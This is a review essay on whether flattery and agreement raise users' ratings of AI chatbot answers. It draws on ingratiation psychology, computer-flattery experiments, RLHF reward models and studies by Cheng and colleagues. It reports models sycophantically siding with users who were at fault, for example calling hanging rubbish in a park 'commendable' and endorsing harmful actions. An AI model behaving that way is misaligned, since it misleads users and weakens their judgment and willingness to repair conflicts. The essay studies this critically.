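# Flattery and agreement as drivers of users' ratings of AI answers

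## What a rating measures, and what counts as flattery or agreement

Companies that build AI chat systems collect people's ratings of the answers and use them to train later versions. A rating is any judgment a person gives on an answer, whether a score on a scale, a choice between two answers, or a thumbs up or down. People may rate an answer highly because it is correct or useful, or because it praised them or took their side. Ratings given for praise or agreement can push the system towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user when the facts or sound judgment do not warrant it. Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy raises ratings.

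Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a flatmate over housework. One answer assures the user that anyone would have lost their temper. Another suggests that shouting was out of proportion and asks how the evening looked to the flatmate. The user rates the first answer six out of seven and the second four. The user may have preferred the first because it was comforting or because its advice seemed more practical. Or the flatmate may have behaved badly, making the first answer the better one.

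*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment based on four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose disputes in which the top comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had cleared them. This made it less likely that an answer clearing the poster would be rated higher simply for being right. The 804 participants each imagined being one of the posters and read either an answer that cleared them or a rewritten version that found them in the wrong. They then rated the answer's quality from 1 to 7 and how likely they were to use the AI again for similar questions. Separate items measured trust in the system's ability ("capable", "dependable") and in its morals ("has integrity"). Each participant saw only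 one answer, so the study compares the average ratings of two groups.

### Scales, choices and thumbs

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of dialogue systems, points out that a rater scoring an answer from 1 to 7 needs a standard and has to apply it consistently. Two people who liked an answer equally may still give it a 5 and a 7. The wording of the question also matters. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had participants judge trust, competence and warmth separately, with three items for each. A rater asked only one question, about "quality", has to combine all three in a single number, so an answer's warmth can make up for its lack of competence.

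A choice between two answers needs no such standard, since the rater only has to say which is better. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the choice doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was or why the rater chose it. A user who could hardly decide and a user who took offence at one of the answers leave identical data if they choose the same answer.

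Who chooses, and what they are told to do, also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three large collections of preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person chose. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between answers that usually come from different models. For HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, which was meant to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. A crowdworker who pretends to have written a request about a quarrel has no side of their own to defend, so a weak preference for agreement in such data may understate the preference of someone who is actually in the quarrel.

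Scores and choices do not reliably agree with each other either. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected annotators' scores for answers shown one at a time and for answers shown in pairs. It turned the paired scores into a ranking, which was inconsistent with the single scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities when they see a rival answer. If so, a preference for agreeable answers that appears in one format may not appear in the other.

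Thumbs data, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users give in a deployed product, are useful because they come from people with a real question and perhaps a real quarrel. But in a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs on only about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's report on a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes users who skipped the thumb when the system asked a clarifying question and clicked once it gave a concrete answer. Users also tended to click at the end of a chat, where thanks and good-nights are common. A click doesn't show how much the user liked or disliked the answer, or why, and the user may be rating the whole conversation, or its ending, more than the answer beside the click.

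### What an answer can do to please

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. It can be about the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). Flattery is praise beyond what the person or the work merits, so the same sentence can be flattery in one case and not in another. Saying "Great job" to a five-year-old who solves a simple sum is ordinary encouragement, but saying it to an engineer who solves the same sum is flattery.

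Vennemeyer and colleagues express that intuition as a formula. They give the user's contribution a quality score V between 0 and 1, and the user an expected ability E on the same scale. Warranted praise W rises with the difference V − E and levels off at a ceiling. If P is the praise in the answer, the excess is max(0, P − W), so an answer that praises too little has an excess of zero. When a child with an expected ability of, say, 0.2 gets a sum right (V = 1), the difference is 0.8. For an engineer with an expected ability near 1, it is almost zero. The formula still depends on judgment about what praise is warranted, because the researchers fitted it to their own labels, and where encouragement becomes flattery is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled answers independently agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is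 perfect agreement) and less well with the researchers (0.45).

Agreement means endorsing the user's claim, opinion or action, whether or not it is correct. An answer can agree with a user without praising them, or flatter them while contradicting them. Agreeing with a user's claim is also different from approving of their action. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the reply rejects that belief but takes the user's side by saying they did what was right for them.

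*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of such approval from requests for personal advice. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. Human readers blamed the poster, but GPT-4o did not, and called the intention to clean up "commendable". An answer can also please the user by not challenging the question's premise. Another user had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and wanted to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that fear was a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. But accepting the user's framing is often simply helpful. Human advisers did it in 60% of their answers, compared with 90% for the models.

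Another kind of answer avoids saying no. A human adviser wrote "End it" to someone whose partner had stolen their medication, while GPT-4o listed steps to consider, beginning with open communication. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) calls this indirectness and counts only advice offered as an optional suggestion instead of a verdict or an instruction. Warm words alone do not count, since a firm verdict can also be sympathetic.

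A warm tone is separate from all of these. Telling someone who panics before a presentation "That sounds really stressful" endorses no claim and praises nobody. It is a form of validation, which means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are reasonable. Telling the user in the flatmate quarrel that their anger is understandable is different from telling them that shouting was justified, but the two can sound almost the same. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) makes this point about emotional support, where an answer can endorse a user's moral judgment of somebody else in the same gentle language that it uses to soothe. An experiment that varies tone and endorsement together cannot show which of them the raters liked.

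### Agreement that is correct, mistaken or neither

Agreement alone is not sycophancy. An AI should agree with a user who says that Paris is the capital of France, but not with one who says it is Nice. Other questions, such as whether to forgive a sister or which of two poems is better, have no right answer to check against. A study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will therefore overestimate how common it is.

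Bhattacharjee and colleagues build this distinction into their measure. They first label each user claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. The last label covers personal experiences that nobody else can check. Then they place the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They count an answer as a failure if it shows "inappropriate agreement", meaning validation where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. An assistant that disputed everything would avoid sycophancy but be useless. They call the opposite error inappropriate pushback, which is when an answer strongly challenges a valid claim.

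Unwarranted agreement is harder to identify when a question has no right answer, and such questions are common. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists relationship problems, moral dilemmas and emotional crises among the things people now discuss with language models. Researchers usually use other people's answers in place of a correct one. Cheng and colleagues use the top Reddit comment for the disputes they study, and acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms. Commenters who have read only one side of a quarrel can also be wrong about it. If a model takes the user's side when the commenters don't, its agreement is probably unwarranted, but this is weaker evidence than a factual error would be.

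Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object to the word "sycophancy". A sycophant ordinarily fawns to gain something, and the Greek original came to mean a person who made false accusations for profit. Research on language models adopted the word but neglected human perception. Batzner and colleagues reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy, including adding an invented persona to a question to see whether the answer shifts, and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answer as sycophantic. Only one used human evaluators, who judged the model's overall performance. Where a study hasn't measured whether people perceive sycophancy, they recommend a plainer term such as "agreeableness bias".

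The criticism was fair, and later work has met part of it. Yu and Rau ask participants directly, with six statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." But participants' perceptions alone can't establish whether an answer was sycophantic. Another of the statements, that the response aligned with the participant's point of view, is equally true of an answer that agrees with a correct view. And people who believe they were in the right have little reason to notice that an answer sided with them too readily. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, participants described the AI that sided with them as objective about as often as the one that found fault with them. Perceived sycophancy and unwarranted agreement are therefore different, and a study can measure one without the other. When sycophancy is defined by what the facts or sound judgment warrant, an answer can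 be sycophantic even if the AI has no motive and the user suspects nothing.

### How ratings become training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model that has learned to continue text on examples of questions with good answers, until it responds in that form. Next, they collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and produces a single number that should be higher for answers people would choose. Finally, the language model generates many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often.

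In that last step, the reward model's score stands in for the human raters. Lambert calls this score "at best a proxy objective". It is a proxy because the reward model learns from the texts and the raters' choices, but not from the reasons for those choices. If raters chose the agreeing answer more often, agreement can come to raise the score, even if they chose it because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach a general link between agreement and reward.

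Clicks can be used in the same way. CharacterFlywheel describes a model trained to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar method that records a heart emoji from the user as a 1. How much a slight lean towards agreement then grows depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes the model towards highly scored answers.

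### Three views of what users reward

Cheng and colleagues argue that users reward agreement even when it harms their judgment. Their participants rated answers that sided with them higher for quality and trust, and became more certain that they had been right. Yu and Rau's results suggest that flattery helps only up to a point, since trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as answers went from critical to effusive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validating answers, often strongest where the user's claim was valid, which supports the view that users mostly reward agreement when it is warranted.

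Some of this disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. A default model, one used with no added instruction to be more or less agreeable, is not a neutral starting point. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested four versions of an assistant, from objective to heavily sycophantic, and the version without added instructions already agreed with users 71.7% to 79.9% of the time. Adding flattery to such a model tests whether people want more than they already get, while comparing an answer that sides with the user to one that says "you are in the wrong" tests whether they mind hearing criticism.

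The views differ most clearly on whether raters still prefer the agreeing answer when the user is wrong. They also differ on how large the preference is and whether it keeps growing as the flattery increases. It matters to developers whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings turns a slight preference into a strong one.

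## What psychology found about flattery, from people and from computers

Social psychologists have run experiments on flattery since the 1960s, and in the 1990s some of them began testing flattery from computers. They measured much of what people now rate in AI answers, including liking, trust and apparent ability. In some experiments, the researchers wrote the praise in advance and gave it regardless of how well people had done, so any effect on people's judgments came from the praise and not from good work.

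### Ingratiation and its dilemma

The American social psychologist Edward E. Jones gave the subject its framework in *Ingratiation* (1964), where he defined ingratiation as strategic behaviour "illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in their view of one's personal qualities. It is illicit because people normally take a compliment as a report of what the speaker thinks, and an ingratiator exploits that expectation by choosing the compliment for its effect. Someone who admires a colleague's talk and says so isn't ingratiating, even if the colleague likes them better for it.

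The tactics Jones described included praising the other person, adopting their opinions and presenting oneself attractively. Doing favours is another common tactic. Praising people and adopting their opinions are the human counterparts of flattery and agreement in AI answers.

All of these tactics face what Jones called the ingratiator's dilemma. The more a person depends on someone, the more tempting it is to flatter them and the easier the motive is to see. An employee whose promotion depends on a manager has more to gain from praising the manager than somebody in another department does, and the manager knows it. The manager therefore gives less weight to "That was the best presentation I've heard all year" when it comes from that employee.

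Skilled flatterers can hide their motive. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, describes people who agree with a powerful person on important issues and disagree on minor ones, so that their agreement looks independent. It also describes effective praise as specific, not excessive, and about something for which the person wants approval but lacks confidence. An experienced surgeon learns little from hearing that she operates well, but she may be delighted to hear that her first short story is good. Someone who shows a chatbot a first draft is in much the same position as the surgeon with her story.

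Ingratiation does seem to work. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. A manager can like a flatterer more and still report their sales figures accurately. If the same holds for AI answers, praise should raise scores for friendliness more than scores for accuracy. The effect also varied with the tactic and how transparent it was, as Jones's dilemma would suggest.

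The effect of flattery also depends on how much else the judge knows. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled studies of impression management, which includes self-promotion as well as flattery. People used these tactics more in job interviews than at work, and self-promotion improved interview ratings more than ratings of job performance. An interviewer has an hour and a CV to go on, while a supervisor has seen months of work. A user who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar illness is closer to the interviewer, since the manner of the answer may be most of what the user can judge, while a programmer is closer to the supervisor because they can test the suggested code by running it.

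### Why targets believe what onlookers doubt

People who watch flattery tend to judge it more harshly than the people who receive it. The Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk reported in 1998 that likeable behaviour towards superiors makes observers suspicious. In *Impressions of impression management*, researchers concluded that readers can suspect an ulterior motive as spontaneously as they infer any other trait. Participants read short descriptions of people such as John, who volunteered to help paint his boss's house and could have been either helpful or ingratiating. They then did a relearning task, which relies on the fact that people learn a pairing faster if they have already made the connection themselves.

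Onlookers also judge the person who accepts the flattery. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 participants in all. Observers often thought leaders who granted favours to flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery, and this also affected what observers thought of the leaders' organisations.

Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002) examines why targets of flattery believe the flatterer more readily than onlookers do. On her account, onlookers are quicker to doubt the flatterer's sincerity because a compliment to somebody else does nothing for their own self-esteem. Targets could work out the same doubts, but they have little wish to because they want to believe good things about themselves.

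Besides vanity, people may believe praise more readily than onlookers do because they know more about their own work. Someone who spent a month on a report knows about the effort and the discarded drafts, and may find "thorough" a fair description when an onlooker can't tell. Giving praise at random weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who already think well of their work will find most praise plausible.

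Some support for the motivational account comes from a case where the target has a reason not to believe the flattery. *When flattery gets you nowhere (2008)* examined people in relationships who received flattering comments from an attractive person other than their partner. It proposed that they attribute the comments to the situation, and so protect the relationship from a possible threat. If so, people can discount flattery when they have a reason to.

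Onlookers are not neutral judges of flattery either. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied compliments that seemed sincere. Observers could think well of the flatterer on reflection, but they also spontaneously compared themselves with the person praised, which made them envious. They were more envious when that person was a student at their own university. An annotator who reads a stranger's conversation with a chatbot probably has little to envy, but may still dislike praise that the stranger enjoyed.

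This difference is relevant to how companies collect ratings. A user who rates an answer about their own poem is a target, while a paid annotator who reads the same exchange is an onlooker. If the pattern from human flattery holds, praise will raise the user's rating and lower the annotator's.

### Praise that people see through

Recognising flattery doesn't necessarily cancel its effect. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). They distinguished explicit attitudes, which people reach on reflection, from implicit attitudes, which form automatically and outside awareness. Participants read a leaflet in which a fictional department store complimented their fashion sense, though it had never seen their clothes and was plainly trying to sell them something.

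In one experiment, described by the researchers' university (HKUST, 2010), some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried group rated the leaflet far more favourably and thought the store more sincere. Chan and Sengupta took the quick answers to reflect people's implicit attitude, before they had time to correct for the obvious sales motive.

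In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had not flattered them. 54% of those who chose at once took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. The researchers suggested that by then the conscious correction had become less accessible while the good feeling remained. Alternatively, people may have forgotten why they had distrusted the store before they forgot that they liked it. Either way, a judgment made straight after the flattery underestimates its later effect.

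These numbers are imprecise. According to HKUST, one study in this work had 55 students. If the coupon experiment was about as large, with half the participants in each group, the gap of 26 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. This suggests a real difference, but its size is very uncertain.

In a further experiment, participants learned of drawbacks to the store, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered opinion of it fell, but their implicit opinion stayed favourable. Chan and Sengupta also found that flattery improved participants' implicit opinion of the store less if they had first written about a good quality of their own. This fits Vonk's account, since people who already feel good about themselves have less need for a compliment.

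Ratings may therefore not match return visits. A user might groan at "What a brilliant question!" and give the answer a thumbs-down, yet still prefer that chatbot a few days later. But users can also rate an answer in less than five seconds, and a rating that quick may reflect their first warm reaction to the flattery, before they correct for it.

### Agreement without praise

Agreement can make people like someone even without praise. The American psychologist Donn Byrne showed this in experiments that began around 1961. Students filled in a questionnaire about their opinions. Later Byrne gave each of them a questionnaire supposedly completed by a stranger, which the experimenter had filled in to match or contradict the student's own answers. Students liked the stranger more when the answers matched. They also judged the stranger more intelligent, better informed and more moral, although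 they had seen only the answers. In later experiments Byrne varied the share of matching answers, and liking rose with it.

R. Matthew Montoya and colleagues pooled the research on similarity and liking in 2008. Similarity predicted liking when people had only read about each other or had met briefly. In established relationships, perceived similarity still predicted liking, but actual similarity did not reliably do so. A few minutes with a chatbot are more like a brief meeting than an established relationship. If perceived agreement matters more than actual agreement, an answer that opens with "You're right that..." may get some of the benefit of agreeing even if the rest of it disagrees.

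The finding extends to computers, at least broadly. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) cites earlier experiments in which people preferred computers similar to themselves.

Two explanations are common. One is that agreement is pleasant because it reassures people that they see the world correctly. The other is that agreement is evidence about the other person, because anyone who believes their own opinions must think that people who share them are more often right. Byrne's students may have judged the stranger intelligent for this second reason, which would have been a reasonable inference rather than vanity.

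To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a user is 80% sure that a tenant may withhold rent when the boiler breaks, and believes that an AI system gets 90% of such questions right. If the system agrees, the user should put the chance that it is correct at (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 97%. If it disagrees, the chance is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. The user should think the system is probably right even when it disagrees, but much more likely to be right when it agrees. A user who cares only about accuracy will therefore score the agreeing answer higher, whether or not tenants may in fact withhold rent.

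A higher rating for agreement doesn't by itself show that the user wanted agreement. A disagreeing answer can be rated as highly if it gives reasons the user can check, such as the text of the relevant law. Where no such reasons exist, as in many personal quarrels, the user's prior opinion influences the rating more.

Siding with someone against a third party is a related tactic. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people respond to computers, searched the social science literature for simple ways unpopular people make friends. Nass and Yen report in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that the most powerful one he found was to create a scapegoat. He applied it to Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft's office software that many users disliked. The redesigned Clippy asked whether its advice had helped. If the user clicked "no", it said it was angry and proposed a complaint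 to Microsoft. It sided with the user but offered no praise or better advice. An AI answer that finds fault with a user's flatmate or former partner may please the user for the same reason.

### The wish to be seen accurately

People do not always prefer the kinder judgment. William Swann, another American psychologist, argued that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this makes their dealings with others predictable. He called this self-verification. It conflicts with the wish for praise only in people who have a poor opinion of themselves. Such people tended to choose to meet an evaluator who had judged them unfavourably over one who had judged them well when Swann and his colleagues gave them the choice.

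The two wishes seem to affect different judgments. In an experiment Swann's group published in 1987, people with a low opinion of themselves felt better after favourable feedback but found unfavourable feedback more accurate. The same compliment could therefore raise a score for enjoyment and lower one for accuracy. A student who knows that an essay is weak may be cheered up by reading that it is "a compelling piece of work" but trust the next comment less.

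Swann and colleagues later found that even people with a poor opinion of themselves favoured the flattering evaluator when they were rushed or distracted. Comparing a judgment with one's view of oneself takes more effort than enjoying praise, which takes almost none. Chan and Sengupta's hurried and unhurried readers differed in a similar way, although their work concerns whether the flatterer is sincere, while Swann's concerns whether the praise is true of oneself.

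Self-verification is also a reason to expect praise to affect users differently, and to affect the same user differently from task to task. A confident engineer may welcome praise for a design but find the same praise absurd for a watercolour. Averages over many people can hide these differences, because praise will appear to please everybody if most users think fairly well of what they submit.

### Computers in the flatterer's place

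Nass and his Stanford colleague Byron Reeves tested whether such results apply to machines. They took a finding about people, crossed out "person", substituted "computer", and reran the original experiment with a computer in that role. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes this method and lists among the findings that "People like to be praised by other people, even if the praise is undeserved". The book's general claim, which gave it its title, is that people respond to computers and other media by the rules they use for each other, automatically and without believing that the machine is a person.

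In one experiment, Reeves and Nass had 22 participants learn 20 facts from a computer that showed only text and buttons. After the participants took a test, the computer displayed a message praising its own performance. Half the participants then evaluated the computer on the same machine, while the other half answered identical questions on a machine across the room. Those who stayed at the same machine gave more positive ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. Reeves and Nass interpret this as the politeness people show when someone asks "How am I doing?"

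A second experiment replaced the other machine with a paper questionnaire, and a third used voices. Both gave the same result. The participants used computers daily, and many wrote programs. All said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass advised companies not to let a product collect opinions of itself, which is what a thumbs-up button in a chat window does. They also recommended asking people to compare two products, since people busy comparing don't think about being polite. Politeness that raises every rating equally would do little harm to such a comparison. It would matter more if people felt obliged to give kind answers higher ratings.

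Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, applied the method to flattery. Forty-one participants worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback. One group received "sincere praise", another received flattery (insincere praise), and a third received generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise had no connection with how well they did. Nass and Yen later wrote that the researchers had told these participants that the computer could not evaluate them.

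Compared with the generic group, flattered participants were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Participants who received sincere praise responded similarly. The result for performance is perhaps the most surprising, because participants knew the flattery was unrelated to how they had done. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person.

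The experiment was small for such a broad conclusion, with 41 people in three groups of about 14. Researchers often measure an effect by the standardized difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. With groups this small, that difference has to be nearly 0.8, which is large by convention, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Any significant effect in an experiment this size will therefore look large, even if the true effect is modest and the sample happened to exaggerate it. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery. No group received feedback from a person, so the comparison with human flattery rests on other studies.

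Later experiments gave mixed results. Johnson and Gardner describe a study they ran with a third researcher, in which flattery worked only on participants with a lot of computer experience. These participants tended to think the computer's statements were true, felt better after the praise and judged the computer's performance more favourably. Most people in the researchers' informal survey expected the opposite, reasoning that experienced users know a computer is only a tool.

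Johnson and Gardner's next experiment, on teams, showed the same split. Among 60 students, they found no overall effect of placing people in a team with a computer. But among the 28 experienced students, those with a computer as a team-mate rated the quality of its information lower, at an average of 4.6 against 6.1 for those who worked alone. The researchers suggest that participants treated the computer as a disappointing member of their own group, as people sometimes do with each other. They may be right, but a theory that counts both warmer and colder treatment of a computer as evidence that people treat it socially is hard to refute.

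Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, found that flattery could make people like a computer more but rely on it less. In one of her two experiments, participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. The suspicion disappeared when they did a second task at the same time. In the other experiment, participants who scored low on a measure of rational thinking were less likely to accept the computer's suggestions when it had flattered them.

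A more humanlike voice did not increase the effect of a computer's flattery in *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers (2010)*. Participants played a trivia game with a computer that used either a recorded human voice or synthetic speech. They evaluated the human-voiced computer more positively and followed its suggestions more often.

*Criticism or Praise* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) compared spoken and text feedback from a computer. Participants who received criticism in text reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability, remembered more, and considered the computer more intelligent. If people take severity as a sign of intelligence, they may rate an AI system as more competent when its answer is critical, even if they would score that answer lower for warmth.

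### From laboratory computers to AI answers

The research suggests that praise in AI answers should affect users' liking and mood more than their judgment of accuracy. It should have more effect on a user who is tired or busy than on one who has time to wonder why it is there. Users should be more forgiving of praise than outside annotators are, and it may bring users back even when they rated it poorly. Agreement should make the system seem more competent as well as more likable, because users take it as evidence that the system is right.

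Some features of AI systems could make the effects stronger than in these experiments. Jones's dilemma depends on the target seeing what the flatterer stands to gain, and a chatbot isn't seeking a promotion. The company behind it may want the user's subscription, but people don't necessarily think of the company. None of Reeves and Nass's participants said they had considered the programmer in their evaluations. A language model can also praise specific parts of the user's work, such as the third paragraph or a particular line of code. Such praise is much more specific than a department store's leaflet, and users haven't been told that it is unrelated to the quality of their work.

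People may also see machines as impartial. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments in which participants made moral judgments with an AI voice agent, for example about a restaurant bill that charged them too little. They liked a humanlike agent better but were more influenced by a robotic one. The researcher attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. On this evidence, a compliment in a flat, technical tone might be more convincing than an effusive one because it sounds like an objective assessment.

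Other differences could make the effects weaker. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants converse by text with a computer program and led some of them to believe it was a person. That group did much more to build a relationship, although both groups received replies from the same script. If people enjoy compliments partly because being liked by a person can lead to friendship or help later, praise from a chatbot should please them less.

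The effect of repeated flattery is harder to predict from this research, because most of these experiments lasted a single session. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may notice that it calls every question excellent, which makes the praise uninformative. The user might come to discount it, as the manager does with the ambitious employee, or might keep enjoying it while knowing it is empty, as Fogg and Nass's participants did during one task.

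The computer experiments also dealt mostly with praise for work on an unimportant task. None of them had a computer take the user's side in a quarrel where the user was at fault, as Cheng and colleagues later did with a language model. Someone who has just shouted at a flatmate has much more reason to defend their behaviour than a laboratory participant has to defend their performance in a computer exercise, and stands to lose more if the answer is wrong.

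## The view that users reward agreement even when it harms their judgment

People often ask for advice about a quarrel because they want an outside opinion. A friend who has heard only one side can still ask how the other person felt, or suggest an apology. Cheng and colleagues argue that an AI system that simply sides with the user doesn't provide this outside view, and that users rate it more highly anyway. They suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous and honourable, so they seek out conversations that support that self-image. They also cite research in which people judged an algorithm fairer and more trustworthy after it decided in their favour. Someone who leaves such a conversation pleased, more certain and convinced that the advice was fair has no reason to rate it poorly.

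Researchers can test whether people prefer agreement by comparing their ratings of agreeing and disagreeing answers. Testing whether the agreement harmed their judgment is harder, because it requires a standard for what they should have concluded.

### How often models side with users

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often AI systems take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on three sets of text. These were 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist; 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had blamed the poster; and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

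GPT-4o then sorted the answers by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly rejected it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsing answers divided by the number that either endorsed or rejected. Two human annotators also sorted a sample and largely agreed with GPT-4o on which answers endorsed and which rejected.

The journal article reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Counts in an October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this figure is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time on average, more than twice the human advisers' rate of 39%. The models also judged the poster not at fault in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

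These rates exclude answers that took no clear position, which were most of them. On the advice requests, this removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and 69% of the human ones. Among all answers, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user's action 19% of the time and the human advisers did so 12% of the time, a much smaller gap. The Reddit comparison also makes the models look further from human opinion than they are. The human rate there is 0% only because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned, and an individual reader would surely have cleared some of the posters. The researchers tested models available in 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

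### Imagined conflicts and real ones

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of the four Reddit disputes described earlier. One poster had told his parents about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. The news got out, and the brother's wife spent the rest of Christmas in tears. The agreeing answer was the one GPT-4o gave without being told which side to take. It called sharing happy news natural and praised the poster's attempt to be considerate. For the fault-finding answer, the researchers had GPT-4o make the Reddit commenter's argument that the time and place were insensitive. Participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute before giving their ratings.

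The second experiment used the same disputes with 801 new participants. The researchers told some of them that another person had written the answer, and the others that an AI had.

In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers recruited people who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. They chose ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing anyone. They told the agreeing version to respond as someone who found the user's actions "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the fault-finding version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both versions to be polite and empathic, and to suggest no action, such as an apology, unless the user asked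 about it.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored each item after an agreeing answer than after a fault-finding one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Item | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to use again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
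| Trust in ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance alone. Agreement raised quality ratings by 9 to 15% and participants' stated likelihood of returning by about 13%. Willingness to repair, which covers apologising, making amends and changing one's own behaviour, fell by 10 to 28%. Participants also apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages they wrote to the other person after a fault-finding answer, compared with only 50% after an agreeing one.

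Users didn't penalize criticism heavily, though. If 0.46 points is a gain of about 9%, the fault-finding model in the live chat must have averaged about 5 out of 7 for quality. That is a fairly good score, given that the model had maintained for several rounds that the user had behaved unacceptably.

In real conflicts, agreement also changed people's belief that they were right by only about half as much as it did in the first set of imagined ones. Participants probably had firmer opinions about a quarrel they had lived through than about one they had just read, so a single conversation influenced them less.

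How much harm these results show depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which is an imperfect standard. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. The fault-finding model told every participant they were at fault, including any who had done nothing wrong, and for those people the agreeing model gave the better answer. For example, someone who left a sibling off the guest list of a six-person dinner may not owe an apology. The experiments also had no group that received no advice, so they can't show whether agreement made people more certain or criticism made them less certain.

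### Tone, source and apparent objectivity

Agreeing answers might score well just because they sound warm. To test this, the first experiment presented each answer in either a plain, machine-like tone or the tone of a close friend, with roughly the same content. The plain fault-finding answer about the pregnancy opens with "You are in the wrong." The friendly one includes a promise to be honest "as a friend would" and ends with a heart.

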